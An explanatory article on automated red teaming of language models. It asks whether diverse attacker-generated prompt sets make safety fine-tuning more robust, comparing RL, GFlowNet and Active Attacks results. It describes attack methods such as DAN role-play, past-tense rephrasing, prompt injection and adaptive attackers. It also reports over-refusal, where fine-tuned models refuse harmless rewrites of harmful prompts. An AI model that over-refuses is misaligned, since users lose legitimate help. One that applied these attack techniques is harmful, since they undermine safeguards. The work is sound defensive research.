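# Whether diverse red-team attack sets make safety fine-tuning more robust

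## Attack sets, safety fine-tuning and what counts as robust

Red teaming a language model means attacking it, usually before release, to find prompts that make it give harmful answers. To repair the model, developers then pair each prompt with a refusal and train the model further on the pairs. People wrote most of the early attack prompts by hand, which is slow and covers only what the writers think of. In 2022 Perez and colleagues proposed using reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write the prompts, and a lot of later work follows that design.

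An attacker of this kind tends to find one prompt that works and repeat it. Researchers have therefore built attackers that generate varied prompts, and they report that models fine-tuned on varied attacks are better at resisting unseen ones. The variety may not be the cause, because more varied attack sets are often also larger or more potent.

### From attack prompt to refusal

The *target model* is the model that developers attack and then repair. The *attacker model* writes the prompts. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the loop in which the attacker writes a short prompt and the target answers it several times. A classifier reads the prompt with each answer and estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. For most targets the classifier is Llama Guard, Meta's model for recognising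 unsafe text. The attacker's reward rises with the average score. A second term in the reward favours prompts to which an ordinary language model assigns high probability, which keeps the attacker from producing gibberish that happens to trigger the classifier. Each update makes the attacker more likely to write high-reward prompts.

After training the attacker, the researchers draw 1,024 prompts from it to form the *attack set*. To get refusals for these prompts, they give the target each one preceded by an instruction to refuse, and record its reply. *Safety fine-tuning* then trains the target to produce that refusal when given the attack prompt without the instruction.

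Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, use almost the same method. They count an attack as successful when the classifier puts the chance of harm above 0.5. The *attack success rate* is the share of prompts that succeed, and the *defence rate* is the share that fail. Both figures depend on the classifier's judgement of harm, which can be loose. Yun and colleagues cap the target's answers at 30 tokens, a sentence or two, so the classifier scores only the start of each answer. One successful attack they list asks for the standard treatment for tetanus, and learning to refuse that request would not obviously make the target safer.

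### Why attackers repeat themselves

Plain reinforcement learning maximises average reward. If three prompts earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, an attacker that uses them equally often averages 0.8, while one that writes only the first averages 0.9. The objective doesn't reward variety, so the best policy is to repeat the first prompt. The term for natural-sounding prompts works against this by keeping the attacker close to the distribution of ordinary text, but Lee and colleagues still saw their plain reinforcement-learning attacker end with a single prompt. Researchers call this *mode collapse*. It produces a *collapsed attack set*, such as a thousand near-copies of a question about getting into a secure network.

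Attacks can become less diverse even when the target is not learning. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one attacker against a target that kept learning and another against a frozen target. After twelve updates, the attacks on the frozen target had about half the spread of an untrained attacker's, while those on the learning target kept 89% of it. Prompts that resembled earlier successes were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed, so rewarding only success keeps leading the attacker back to similar prompts. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The narrowing itself looks solid, because Tava (2026) had already found it in three runs in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, where spread fell to about 0.62 of its starting value while success kept rising.

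There are three main remedies:

- A novelty bonus, which Hong and colleagues introduced to red teaming in 2024, adds reward when a prompt differs from earlier ones.
- A *GFlowNet attacker* learns to sample prompts in proportion to their reward, so it would write the three prompts above about 37%, 33% and 29% of the time.
- Archive-based search, as in the method Rainbow Teaming, keeps a grid of topics and styles and has a language model rewrite stored prompts to fill the cells with attacks that work.

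None of them reliably solves the problem. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a bonus for distance from a set of reference attacks improved variety under some settings and made training fail completely under others. GFlowNet attackers can collapse too. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the problem to a normalising constant, the sum of rewards over all possible prompts, which the attacker has to estimate as it trains.

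### Measuring variety

The most common measure of diversity is the average cosine distance between prompts. A sentence encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and prompts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two prompts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For example, simplified to two dimensions, three prompts with the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) have pairwise distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, which average 0.53.

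Yun and colleagues noticed that this number can be high even when every prompt asks for the same kind of harm. Their alternative, categorical distance, uses the eleven hazard categories of Llama Guard plus a twelfth for harmless prompts. Two prompts have distance 0 if they are in the same category and 1 if they are not, so the average is the share of pairs in different categories. If three prompts out of five concern privacy, one hate and one fraud, then seven of the ten pairs differ in category and the set scores 0.7.

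Kwon and colleagues count *unique attacks*. They discard the prompts that failed to draw a harmful answer and cluster the rest greedily. In the usual form of greedy clustering, a prompt joins an existing cluster if its cosine similarity to the cluster's first member exceeds a threshold, here 0.7, and otherwise starts a new one. With the three vectors above, the second prompt joins the first (similarity 0.8) and the third starts its own cluster, which makes two unique attacks. A threshold of 0.9 would make three. If the third prompt had failed, the count at 0.7 would be one.

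These measures part company quickly, even on mild prompts.

| | Prompt | Harm category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it wrong to look up a neighbour's home address? | Privacy |
| 2 | Which evenings does my sister's ex-husband spend at the gym? | Privacy |
| 3 | Estimate my manager's salary and savings. | Privacy |
| 4 | Is it wrong to dislike people from another country? | Hate |
| 5 | Is it wrong to fake an injury for the insurance money? | Non-violent crime |

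Prompts 1, 2 and 3 share almost no words, and an encoder would probably place them far apart, but their categorical distance is 0. A human reader would say that prompts 1, 4 and 5 use the same trick on three different subjects, yet their categorical distance is 1, the maximum. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, make this distinction between an attack's goal and its style. To measure style alone, they remove the part of each prompt's vector that the attack goals account for and compare what is left.

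Average distance also doesn't show how many different prompts a set contains. A set of 1,000 prompts could be half near-copies of prompt 2 and half near-copies of prompt 5. If the encoder places those two prompts at right angles, about half of all pairs have distance 1 and the rest have distance near 0, so the average is roughly 0.5. Kwon and colleagues' best attacker scored about the same, 0.48, with 134 unique attacks.

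Counting clusters is also biased, because the count cannot exceed the number of successful prompts and so measures potency as well as variety. Kwon and colleagues also tested an attacker called Jailbreak-R1, whose prompts had an average distance of 0.80 but gave only 75 unique attacks. Only about 7% of its 1,024 prompts worked, or roughly 75, and nearly every one formed its own cluster. The count also depends heavily on the clustering method. When Kwon and colleagues switched to one that groups prompts by density, Jailbreak-R1's count in one comparison fell from 78 to 8, while their own attacker's fell only from 107 to 81.

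A defender presumably cares about the number of distinct tactics, which none of the three measures captures directly. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. They describe attackers that earned their novelty bonus by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text in front of the same trick. Their own measure uses a language model to describe the strategy behind each successful attack and to grade how well the strategies already recorded explain a new one. This is closer to what a defender cares about, but it relies on a language model's judgement at both steps. Beutel and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed metric, so "diverse" in this literature is best read as "diverse by the measure the researchers chose". They also acknowledge that attacks from one method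 with a seemingly high score looked fairly uniform to a human eye.

### What the repaired model has to withstand

A *held-out attack* is one that was not used in fine-tuning. Tests on held-out attacks vary widely in difficulty, and the easiest uses new prompts from the same generator. If that generator has collapsed, its new prompts are copies of the old ones, and a defence rate near 100% shows little more than that the model has memorised them.

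A *cross-attack test* is more demanding. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the target on each generator's attacks, then tests every copy against every generator. But the generators may be similar. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, the reinforcement-learning attackers all start from the same small model, are trained using the same classifier and write at most 20 tokens, so an unseen attack from one of them is not very different from the attacks used in fine-tuning.

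A change of attack style, for instance from blunt questions to role-play, is harder still to defend against. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a target trained alongside a collapsed attacker struggled with DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known family of prompts for getting the model to play a character without rules. Human attackers go further because they can read a refusal, guess what triggered it and spread the request over several messages, whereas the attackers in Kwon and colleagues' work get a single message each.

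The hardest test is an attacker that adapts to the finished model. He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adaptive attacker. An iterative-adaptive attacker queries the finished model and revises its attack based on the results, while a defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works. Both differ from a static attack, which uses text written before the model was queried. In He and colleagues' tests, the iterative attackers get about 250 attempts at each task. A model that stops 99% of single attempts would still fall to 250 independent attempts about 92% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests may fail however often an attacker rephrases them, but a defence rate from single attempts is still a poor measure of resistance to a persistent attacker.

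This ordering is rough. An unskilled person may well be easier to resist than a strong generator.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A gain can be attributed to variety only if the attack sets being compared differ in variety and in as little else as possible. Most studies match the number of prompts, at around a thousand, but equal totals can mislead. Kwon and colleagues copied the prompts of low-success attackers until each set held roughly 900. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 successes, so each would appear around a dozen times, making a varied attacker's set artificially repetitive. They also mixed the same two public collections of harmful prompts into every set, which dilutes any difference the attackers make.

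The refusals used for fine-tuning should match too. Lee and colleagues have the target model write its own. Kwon and colleagues mention a standard refusal sentence in one place and refusals from a separate Gemma model in another. The choice could matter because a model trained repeatedly on one stock sentence may learn to produce that sentence rather than to recognise attacks.

The number of training steps needs the same care. Yun and colleagues list settings of 200 steps in batches of 1,024 for safety fine-tuning, so the target model sees each prompt in a 1,024-prompt set about 200 times. With the same number of steps, it would see each prompt in a smaller set more often and be more likely to learn by rote.

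Comparisons of attack sets most easily fail to control for attack success rate. Lee and colleagues draw the same number of prompts from every attacker, but against one of their targets the attackers' success rates ranged from 0% to 98%. A target learns little from prompts it already refuses. Keeping only successful prompts, as He and colleagues do, solves this problem but makes the sets unequal in size, because the better attacker supplies more prompts. In one of their comparisons, the sets contained 7,132 and 4,282 attacks. A clean design would keep only successful prompts and then cut the larger set to the size of the smaller.

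The last item is the query budget, the number of times an attacker may try its prompts on the target. When the attack sets are being built, an attacker with more queries can find more attacks, whatever its method. Yun and colleagues give their reinforcement-learning attackers the same number of queries. At test time, every repaired model should face the same number of attempts. Otherwise, a model that withstood 10 attempts may look more robust than one that failed after 250 only because it was attacked fewer times.

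## Why variety might help, and why it might not

The usual argument for varied attack sets is coverage. Lee and colleagues argue that protecting a model against many kinds of attack requires finding many kinds, so that fine-tuning can address each one. Variety helps less the more that training on one kind of attack already protects against the others.

### A simple model of coverage

The model here is an illustration and doesn't describe any real system. Suppose attacks fall into ten equally common kinds. Training on one kind blocks it completely and also blocks a share *s* of the attacks of every other kind. This share is the *spillover*. A collapsed attack set covers one kind, so the target model blocks all of one tenth of attacks and a share *s* of the other nine tenths:

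defence rate = (1 + 9*s*) / 10

When the set covers one of the ten kinds of attack, the defence rate is 64% at *s* = 0.6, and covering all ten would add 36 points. At *s* = 0.95 the rate is 95.5%, so covering all ten would add only 4.5 points. If a set covers *k* kinds, and each protects against the same share *s* of the uncovered attacks, the defence rate is (*k* + (10 − *k*)*s*) / 10.

| Kinds covered | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.95 |
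|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 64% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 72% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The assumption about overlap matters a lot. Suppose training on each of three kinds of attack independently stops 60% of the attacks of an uncovered kind. Only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of those attacks then get through, and the overall defence rate is about 95.5% instead of 72%. In that case, training on a few well-chosen kinds could provide most of the protection.

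Averages also make the collapsed set look better than it is, because a persistent attacker can look for the kind of attack the model resists least and keep using it. Even at *s* = 0.95, at least one of 20 independent attempts of an uncovered kind would succeed about 64% of the time, so variety may be worth having even where it barely changes the average.

Variety can also hurt if it leaves too few prompts of each kind in a set of fixed size. Suppose the target learns nothing about a kind until it has seen 200 examples of it, and the attack set holds 1,000 prompts. Ten kinds with 100 prompts each teach it nothing, while the collapsed set still gives 64% at *s* = 0.6. The best choice is five kinds with 200 prompts each, which gives 80%. Real learning probably has no such sharp threshold, and prompts of different kinds presumably teach something in common. The number needed may also be small.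 In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), a quarter to half of the available attacks often protected about as well as all of them.

### Learning a phrase instead of an intent

Collapsed sets may help less than the model above implies, because a thousand near-copies may teach the target only a phrase rather than a whole kind of attack. If every attack prompt opens with "Is it wrong to", the target can fit the data equally well by refusing requests that are meant to cause harm or by refusing anything that opens with those words. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) traced many failures of deep learning to *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a cue that works in training but fails elsewhere.

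A model may settle on the phrase because training picks up simple features first, a bias that Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point to in *DeShortcut-Align*. Once a simple feature has brought the loss close to zero, little signal remains for learning the harder one. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the push towards a correct output is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that output. If the phrase raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.99, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.01, which leaves a fiftieth of it for learning about intent.

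Liu and colleagues tracked a model during reinforcement learning for safety. During the first 40 steps, refusals came to depend on the chat template, the fixed markers placed around a user's message. From step 40 to step 100, that dependence shrank but over-refusal kept rising, which they attribute to sensitive keywords. After that, reward was near its maximum and the learning signal faded. The keyword explanation is an interpretation, because a growing general tendency to refuse would also raise over-refusal. If the template finding is right, it limits how much varied prompts can help, because every prompt arrives in the same template.

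*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording more directly. GPT-4o rewrote harmful training prompts to remove the harmful intent while keeping the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open it legally and securely. A version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 4% of these harmless rewrites before safety fine-tuning and 100% after fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone. When the fine-tuning data also included ordinary harmless data, it refused 71%, and this rate fell to 45% as further rewrites moved away from the original wording.

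The 71% and 45% fit the shortcut argument well. The result without harmless data fits it less well, since that model still refused 96% of the most distant rewrites, perhaps because it had learned to refuse nearly everything. The experiment shows that familiar wording can trigger a refusal, but it doesn't test the argument's other claim, that harmful requests in unfamiliar wording get through.

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rewrote harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, but a single past-tense attempt succeeded for 57% of them, and at least one of 20 attempts succeeded for 88%. They also tested R2D2, a model whose developers had trained it against one automated attack that searches for strings of odd-looking text. The attack success rate on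 R2D2 rose from 23% with direct requests to 98% with 20 past-tense attempts. Training against that one kind of attack evidently did little to protect the model from a change of tense, although R2D2 was not a strong model to begin with.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, found the same split in a model they trained themselves. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 harmful requests with direct refusals, plus 2,500 helpful examples. The model refused new plain requests well, but did poorly against role-play prompts, ciphers, past-tense questions and persuasion. They explain this with a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which deals with models that train on one kind of data and face another:

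test error ≤ training error + distance between training and test data + a constant

The distance is between the model's internal representations of the two sets of prompts. In this model, the representations of unseen attacks were close to those of helpful requests and far from those of the harmful requests used in training. A varied attack set could shorten the distance by adding more training prompts whose representations are close to those of the test attacks. But the bound only limits how high the error can be, so a shorter distance doesn't guarantee a lower error.

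Wang and colleagues argue that the model already had the knowledge it needed to refuse. When they drew up to 128 answers to each attack and kept the safest, the attack success rate fell by 60% on average. This is a lenient test, because a model that refused an attack only 2% of the time would refuse at least once in 128 independent draws about 92% of the time. Still, the result shows that fine-tuning had not removed the ability to refuse these attacks, so a small amount of the right training might bring it out.

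The shortcut argument supports varying the wording of attacks while keeping the harmful intent the same, which breaks the shortcut. New topics alone leave it intact if every prompt still opens with "Is it wrong to". *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) follows this logic by training a model to give a disguised request the same refusal as the plain one. Harmless prompts that contain the phrase would also break the shortcut, without any new attacks. A broad attack set may still leave gaps. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), refusal training worked on prompts with distinctive wording but did little for those with common phrases such as "for example".

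### Refusal may generalise from few examples

Some evidence suggests that spillover is high, meaning that training on one safety example also protects against many other attacks. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) damaged the safety training of several models and then repaired it by training on a single refusal, to the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%, and the repair lowered it to 0%. The repair lowered Mistral 7B's rate from 98.5% to 16.4%, below its original 23.6%. They argue that the training updates from different safety examples lie mostly along a few shared directions, so one example can move the model in nearly the right direction.

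This result is striking, but it concerns the recovery of old training, because the models had learned to refuse long before the experiment. Zhang and colleagues also selected the example from 256 candidates and tested the models on plain harmful requests rather than new styles of attack.

Training against one style of attack may also protect against others. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) cites evidence that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's internal activity and that successful attacks suppress them. If many attacks exploit the same weakness, training a model to resist one should help it resist the rest.

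Formal results on spillover exist only for much simpler systems. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) considers attacks that append a hostile suffix to a prompt. It proves an error bound that grows with the square root of the suffix length at test time and shrinks in proportion to the length used in training. Ignoring constants, training on suffixes of length 10 is enough to control attacks of length 100. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) explains why training on small shifts in a model's numerical representation of a prompt can protect against attacks written in text. Both proofs concern simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems. They make spillover between closely related attacks plausible, but role-play attacks are very different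 from the attacks in either paper.

Experiments with real models suggest that training on one kind of attack protects well against other attacks of that kind, but less well against different kinds. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense prompts about 50 harmful behaviours, all paired with one stock refusal. On 50 other behaviours, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 0% when these prompts made up 5% of the training data. It fell to 24% when the same prompts made up only 2%, so dilution can weaken protection even if the number of attacks stays the same. Over-refusal rose from 3% to 22% with the 5% mix.

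Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, took one observed example of each of six attack strategies and had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each. Training on these imitations cut attack success more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on unseen variants, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. But the researchers trained a classifier that screens incoming prompts, not the target model. The variants also belonged to the six known strategies, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well the defense would work against a seventh.

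Results across styles are less encouraging. In *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), a model learned to write lists or poems from 10,000 examples, with 50 safety examples mixed in. Safety examples in varied styles helped when the task was lists, but only examples in the same style as the task fully preserved the model's safety. For a known threat, safety examples that match it may work better than varied ones. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports mixed results for models that check other models' behaviour. More varied training data reliably helped them detect scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own goals, but made little difference or did some harm on other unseen problems.

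### Protections can compete

Researchers met many of these problems earlier in image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the model mislabels it. In *adversarial training*, developers train the classifier on these altered pictures. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that existing defences gave little protection against types of attack that were not used in training.

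Even one type of attack can require a lot of training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two overlapping clouds of points in *d* dimensions, one for each class, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. A single labelled point is enough to classify new points with 99% accuracy. If an attacker may shift every coordinate by a small fixed amount, the number of points needed grows roughly with √*d*, whatever the learning method. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, *d* is 3,072 and √*d* is about 55. On CIFAR10, a standard set of such images, their classifier correctly classified all the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images, compared with about 87% of the unaltered test images.

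The theorem is about the number of independent examples. A thousand near-copies of a prompt carry much less information than a thousand separate prompts, which is an argument for variety even within one kind of attack. But Schmidt and colleagues also found a second type of data, closer to black-and-white images, for which a simple thresholding step removed most of the need for extra examples. A follow-up, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), showed that more data can even make an adversarially trained model worse on ordinary inputs.

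Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one classifier can resist several types of attack at once. They studied data with one strong clue to the correct label and many weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong clue withstands small changes to every feature, but fails if the attacker makes one large change to that clue. Adding up the weak clues instead protects against the large change, but leaves the classifier vulnerable to small changes to all of them. They proved that no classifier for this data can do better than guessing on average across the two attacks.

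Results were better on real images. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker pick the more damaging of two attack types for each CIFAR10 image. Classifiers trained on one type got 16.4% and 53.1% of the images right, while the best one trained on both got 61.1%. It could have reached 66.2% if the protections had not conflicted. Variety clearly helped overall, but it weakened each protection somewhat. Training on both types also gave less protection against combinations of them. A classifier trained on both noise and rotation scored 65.7% against whichever was worse, but 56.0% when the attacker could blend them.

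Later work has made the conflict look more manageable. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) linked the problem to research on how models handle unfamiliar data. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a new attack weakens protection against old ones. They also proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the model's outputs, plus a sampling error. Training that penalises this movement improved accuracy against the worst of three attacks by 5.48%. By this reasoning, how well protection carries over to other attacks depends on how stable the model's outputs are as well as on which attacks it has seen.

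The conflict may be milder still in language models. An image classifier has to give different labels to different pictures, but a refusal is a safe answer to any harmful request, in any style. A language model that refused everything would score a perfect defence rate against all ten kinds of attack in the coverage model. The conflict is then mainly between refusing attacks and answering harmless requests, and a defence rate measures only how the model responds to attacks.

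### Predictions that experiments can test

If coverage is what matters, a target trained on a collapsed set should resist new prompts from the same generator but do much worse against prompts from other generators. In the simple model, full variety adds 0.9(1 − *s*) to the defence rate, so the benefit should shrink as spillover (*s*) rises. Cross-attack tests can measure both effects.

If the shortcut argument is right, the same model should both refuse harmless prompts that contain the repeated phrase and answer harmful ones that avoid it. Varying the wording of attacks on existing topics should also help more than adding new topics in the same wording.

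If variety hurts by leaving too few prompts for each kind of attack, the defence rate for an attack set of fixed size should rise as the set covers more kinds and then fall. With a larger set, the peak should come at a greater number of kinds. If variety hurts because protections compete with each other, adding kinds should weaken the existing protections even when each kind keeps its full number of prompts.

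If fine-tuning mostly teaches a general tendency to refuse, a model trained on a collapsed attack set should have a similar defence rate to one trained on a varied set, and both should refuse more harmless requests.

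## Equal-sized attack sets compared in cross-attack tests

The main evidence for varied attack sets comes from two cross-attack tests, both with 1,024 prompts from each generator. Lee and colleagues tested one small model, and Yun and colleagues ran a similar test on four. In both, the most protective set came from an attacker designed for variety. But most of the rival attackers in the first study were so weak that outperforming them is little evidence for variety. The second study is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that a collapsed set protects better than one might expect.

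### Six copies of Gemma

The target in Lee and colleagues' test is Gemma-2b-it, a Google chat model with about two billion parameters. The attackers start from GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. There are six generators:

- ICL (in-context learning) shows a language model a few harmful prompts and has it write another.
- SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains the attacker to imitate existing harmful prompts.
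- REINFORCE is plain reinforcement learning.
- PPO + Novelty is reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus.
- GFlowNet is a GFlowNet attacker with no further training.
- GFlowNet + MLE stores the high-reward prompts that turn up while a GFlowNet attacker trains, then trains a fresh attacker to imitate them. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimation, the ordinary way to train a language model on text.

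A GFlowNet attacker has a temperature setting that trades variety against success, and Lee and colleagues found it hard to get both at once. Against Gemma-2b-it, the imitation stage raised the share of prompts that worked from 11.6% for the finished GFlowNet attacker to 85.2%.

The table gives the attack success rate on each copy for the three generators whose attacks still worked reasonably often after fine-tuning.

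| Attack set used for fine-tuning | ICL attacks | GFlowNet attacks | GFlowNet + MLE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 18.3% | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| SFT | 18.5% | 11.9% | 92.3% |
| ICL | 15.2% | 10.8% | 82.5% |
| REINFORCE | 17.2% | 11.1% | 81.1% |
| GFlowNet | 17.7% | 11.1% | 88.1% |
| GFlowNet + MLE | 1.7% | 0.7% | 3.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the copy trained on GFlowNet + MLE prompts best resists unseen attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods, and that no other copy can resist GFlowNet + MLE attacks. The results support both conclusions, but there is little evidence for the first. REINFORCE and PPO + Novelty attacks scored 0.00% against every copy, so they don't help compare the training sets. Plain GFlowNet is the only informative test among these methods, and the GFlowNet + MLE prompts themselves come from what a GFlowNet attacker found. The ICL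 attacks are a better test because they come from an unrelated method. Their success rate fell from 18.3% to 1.7%, a real gain on held-out attacks.

The two zeros have different causes. PPO + Novelty never found a prompt that worked on Gemma-2b-it, even before fine-tuning. REINFORCE found one and repeated it almost word for word, with a success rate of 98.45% on the model before fine-tuning. That prompt failed on every fine-tuned copy, regardless of its training data.

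This is probably because the prompt exploited a quirk of one model. Lee and colleagues tried the REINFORCE prompts on ten other models. The prompts worked 91% of the time on one version of Mistral and never on the other nine models, which included a slightly newer release of the same Gemma model. An attack this fragile could easily stop working after any small change to the weights. The GFlowNet + MLE prompts succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on the same ten models. In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama 2 7B worked on GPT-4o.

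The copy trained on PPO + Novelty prompts is missing from the table because its published results are too odd to draw conclusions from. Once two apparently swapped entries are switched back, its figures for ICL, GFlowNet and GFlowNet + MLE attacks match the untuned model's to two decimal places. Sampling noise alone should have produced some difference, so the untuned model's results may have been entered in that row by mistake. But that wouldn't explain the row's 0.00% for REINFORCE attacks, where the untuned model's figure is 98.45%.

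The REINFORCE and GFlowNet + MLE sets were both full of prompts that worked, but the REINFORCE set consisted of a thousand near-copies of one odd prompt. Training on it cut the success rates of the three attacks in the table by only 4% to 6% of their original values, while training on the varied GFlowNet + MLE set cut those of the two held-out attacks by more than 90%. This contrast is extreme, so it doesn't show whether a set with fifty tactics would beat one with twenty.

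The other useful comparison is between GFlowNet and GFlowNet + MLE. Both produce varied prompts, but at the rates above, about 118 of the 1,024 GFlowNet prompts would have worked on the untuned model, compared with about 872 of the 1,024 from GFlowNet + MLE. Fine-tuning on the GFlowNet prompts barely lowered the success rate of even that generator's own attacks, from 11.6% to 11.1%. Variety evidently helped little when the target model already refused most of the prompts.

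### Hardening the target between rounds

Yun and colleagues keep the GFlowNet attacker but change what it trains against. Their method, Active Attacks, works as follows:

1. Train an attacker against the target for 1,000 steps and store the prompts that work.
2. Fine-tune the target to refuse the prompts collected so far.
3. Start a new attacker against the hardened target.
4. Repeat until the attackers have had 5,000 steps in total, then train a final attacker to imitate the prompts from all the rounds.

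The attack set is a sample of 1,024 prompts from the final attacker.

The attacker's reward depends on how harmful the target's answers are, so hardening the target changes which prompts earn high rewards. In the earlier example of three prompts with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a GFlowNet attacker writes the first about 37% of the time. If fine-tuning cuts that prompt's reward to 0.05, the attacker writes the three prompts roughly 3%, 52% and 45% of the time. An attacker that maximises reward would switch entirely from the first prompt to the second. The method therefore doesn't need a GFlowNet, and Yun and colleagues report that adding it to REINFORCE and PPO + Novelty also produced stronger attackers.

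Fine-tuning the target on questions about home addresses also blocks some other attacks. This spillover affects what later rounds can find, because the next attacker earns reward only for attacks that the earlier fine-tuning missed. The attacks in the final set therefore cover each other's gaps, which the average distance between prompts doesn't fully measure. A random set with the same average distance might protect less well.

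The rounds of fine-tuning added only 1 hour and 18 minutes to the 22 hours and 34 minutes spent training the GFlowNet attacker. Variety kept rising for about five rounds and then levelled off.

Hardening doesn't always keep attacks varied, however. In Tava's comparison, it only delayed the narrowing. Attacks that resembled earlier successes kept their advantage even right after an update, so the update had not fixed the weakness the attacker was exploiting. Each of Tava's updates used at most 64 attacks, and the attacker stayed the same throughout. Yun and colleagues fine-tune on all the attacks collected so far and use a new attacker each time, which may explain why their attackers produced more varied attacks.

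### What cosine distance missed

Against Qwen2.5 1.5B, the smallest of the four targets, each of the older attackers converged on one subject. The REINFORCE examples that Yun and colleagues print are nearly identical questions about getting into a secure network. The PPO + Novelty examples are all requests for weaknesses in a network, varying in the type of weakness or the attack it would allow. The GFlowNet examples are all questions about how to find the home or current location of a person, such as a neighbour, a friend or a resident of the United States.

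Changing "neighbour" to "friend" in a question raises the average cosine distance, although both versions belong to the privacy category. PPO + Novelty also bases its bonus on cosine similarity, so the attacker can raise both its bonus and its diversity score by changing details within one subject.

Active Attacks found prompts in six of Llama Guard's eleven hazard categories, including violent crime, hate and sexual content. Many of the prompts are still short questions similar in form, so the method seems to have added more variety in topic than in style. If the shortcut argument is right, variety in topic is less valuable, which makes the strong defence results more surprising.

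### Results on four targets

Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B, with three runs for each combination of target and attack set. Their "GFlowNet" includes the imitation stage, so it corresponds to GFlowNet + MLE in the earlier study. Averaged over the four targets and all six generators, the defence rate rises from 39.6% without fine-tuning to 99.7% after fine-tuning on the Active Attacks set.

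The six-generator average overstates how well the weaker sets work. The untuned models already block about 98% of ICL and SFT attacks, which make up a third of the average. The average also includes each reinforcement-learning set's results on attacks from its own generator. The last column of the table leaves out both, and averages only over unseen attacks from the attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

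| Attack set | Success on untuned targets | Defence rate, all six generators | Defence rate, unseen trained attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.6% | 10.3% |
| ICL | 2% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| SFT | 2% | 55.8% | 34.0% |
| REINFORCE | 92% | 81.5% | 63.6% |
| PPO + Novelty | 82% | 82.9% | 66.3% |
| GFlowNet | 97% | 91.0% | 82.9% |
| Active Attacks | 89% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The gap between REINFORCE and Active Attacks doubles, from 18 points to 36. The recalculated column still slightly favours Active Attacks, because models trained on the other sets are tested on Active Attacks prompts, which are the hardest for them, and the model trained on Active Attacks isn't. If the test includes only unseen attacks from REINFORCE, PPO + Novelty and GFlowNet, the defence rates are 72.9%, 73.7%, 88.5% and 99.7%, in the same order as the table. The ranking doesn't change, but GFlowNet is closer to Active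 Attacks.

This study is much fairer than the first because the four reinforcement-learning attackers all had high success rates on the untuned targets. The GFlowNet set contained the most prompts that worked and the REINFORCE set the second most, yet the Active Attacks set protected better than either. Its prompts worked less often than GFlowNet's on all four targets, so a higher success rate can't explain why it is better.

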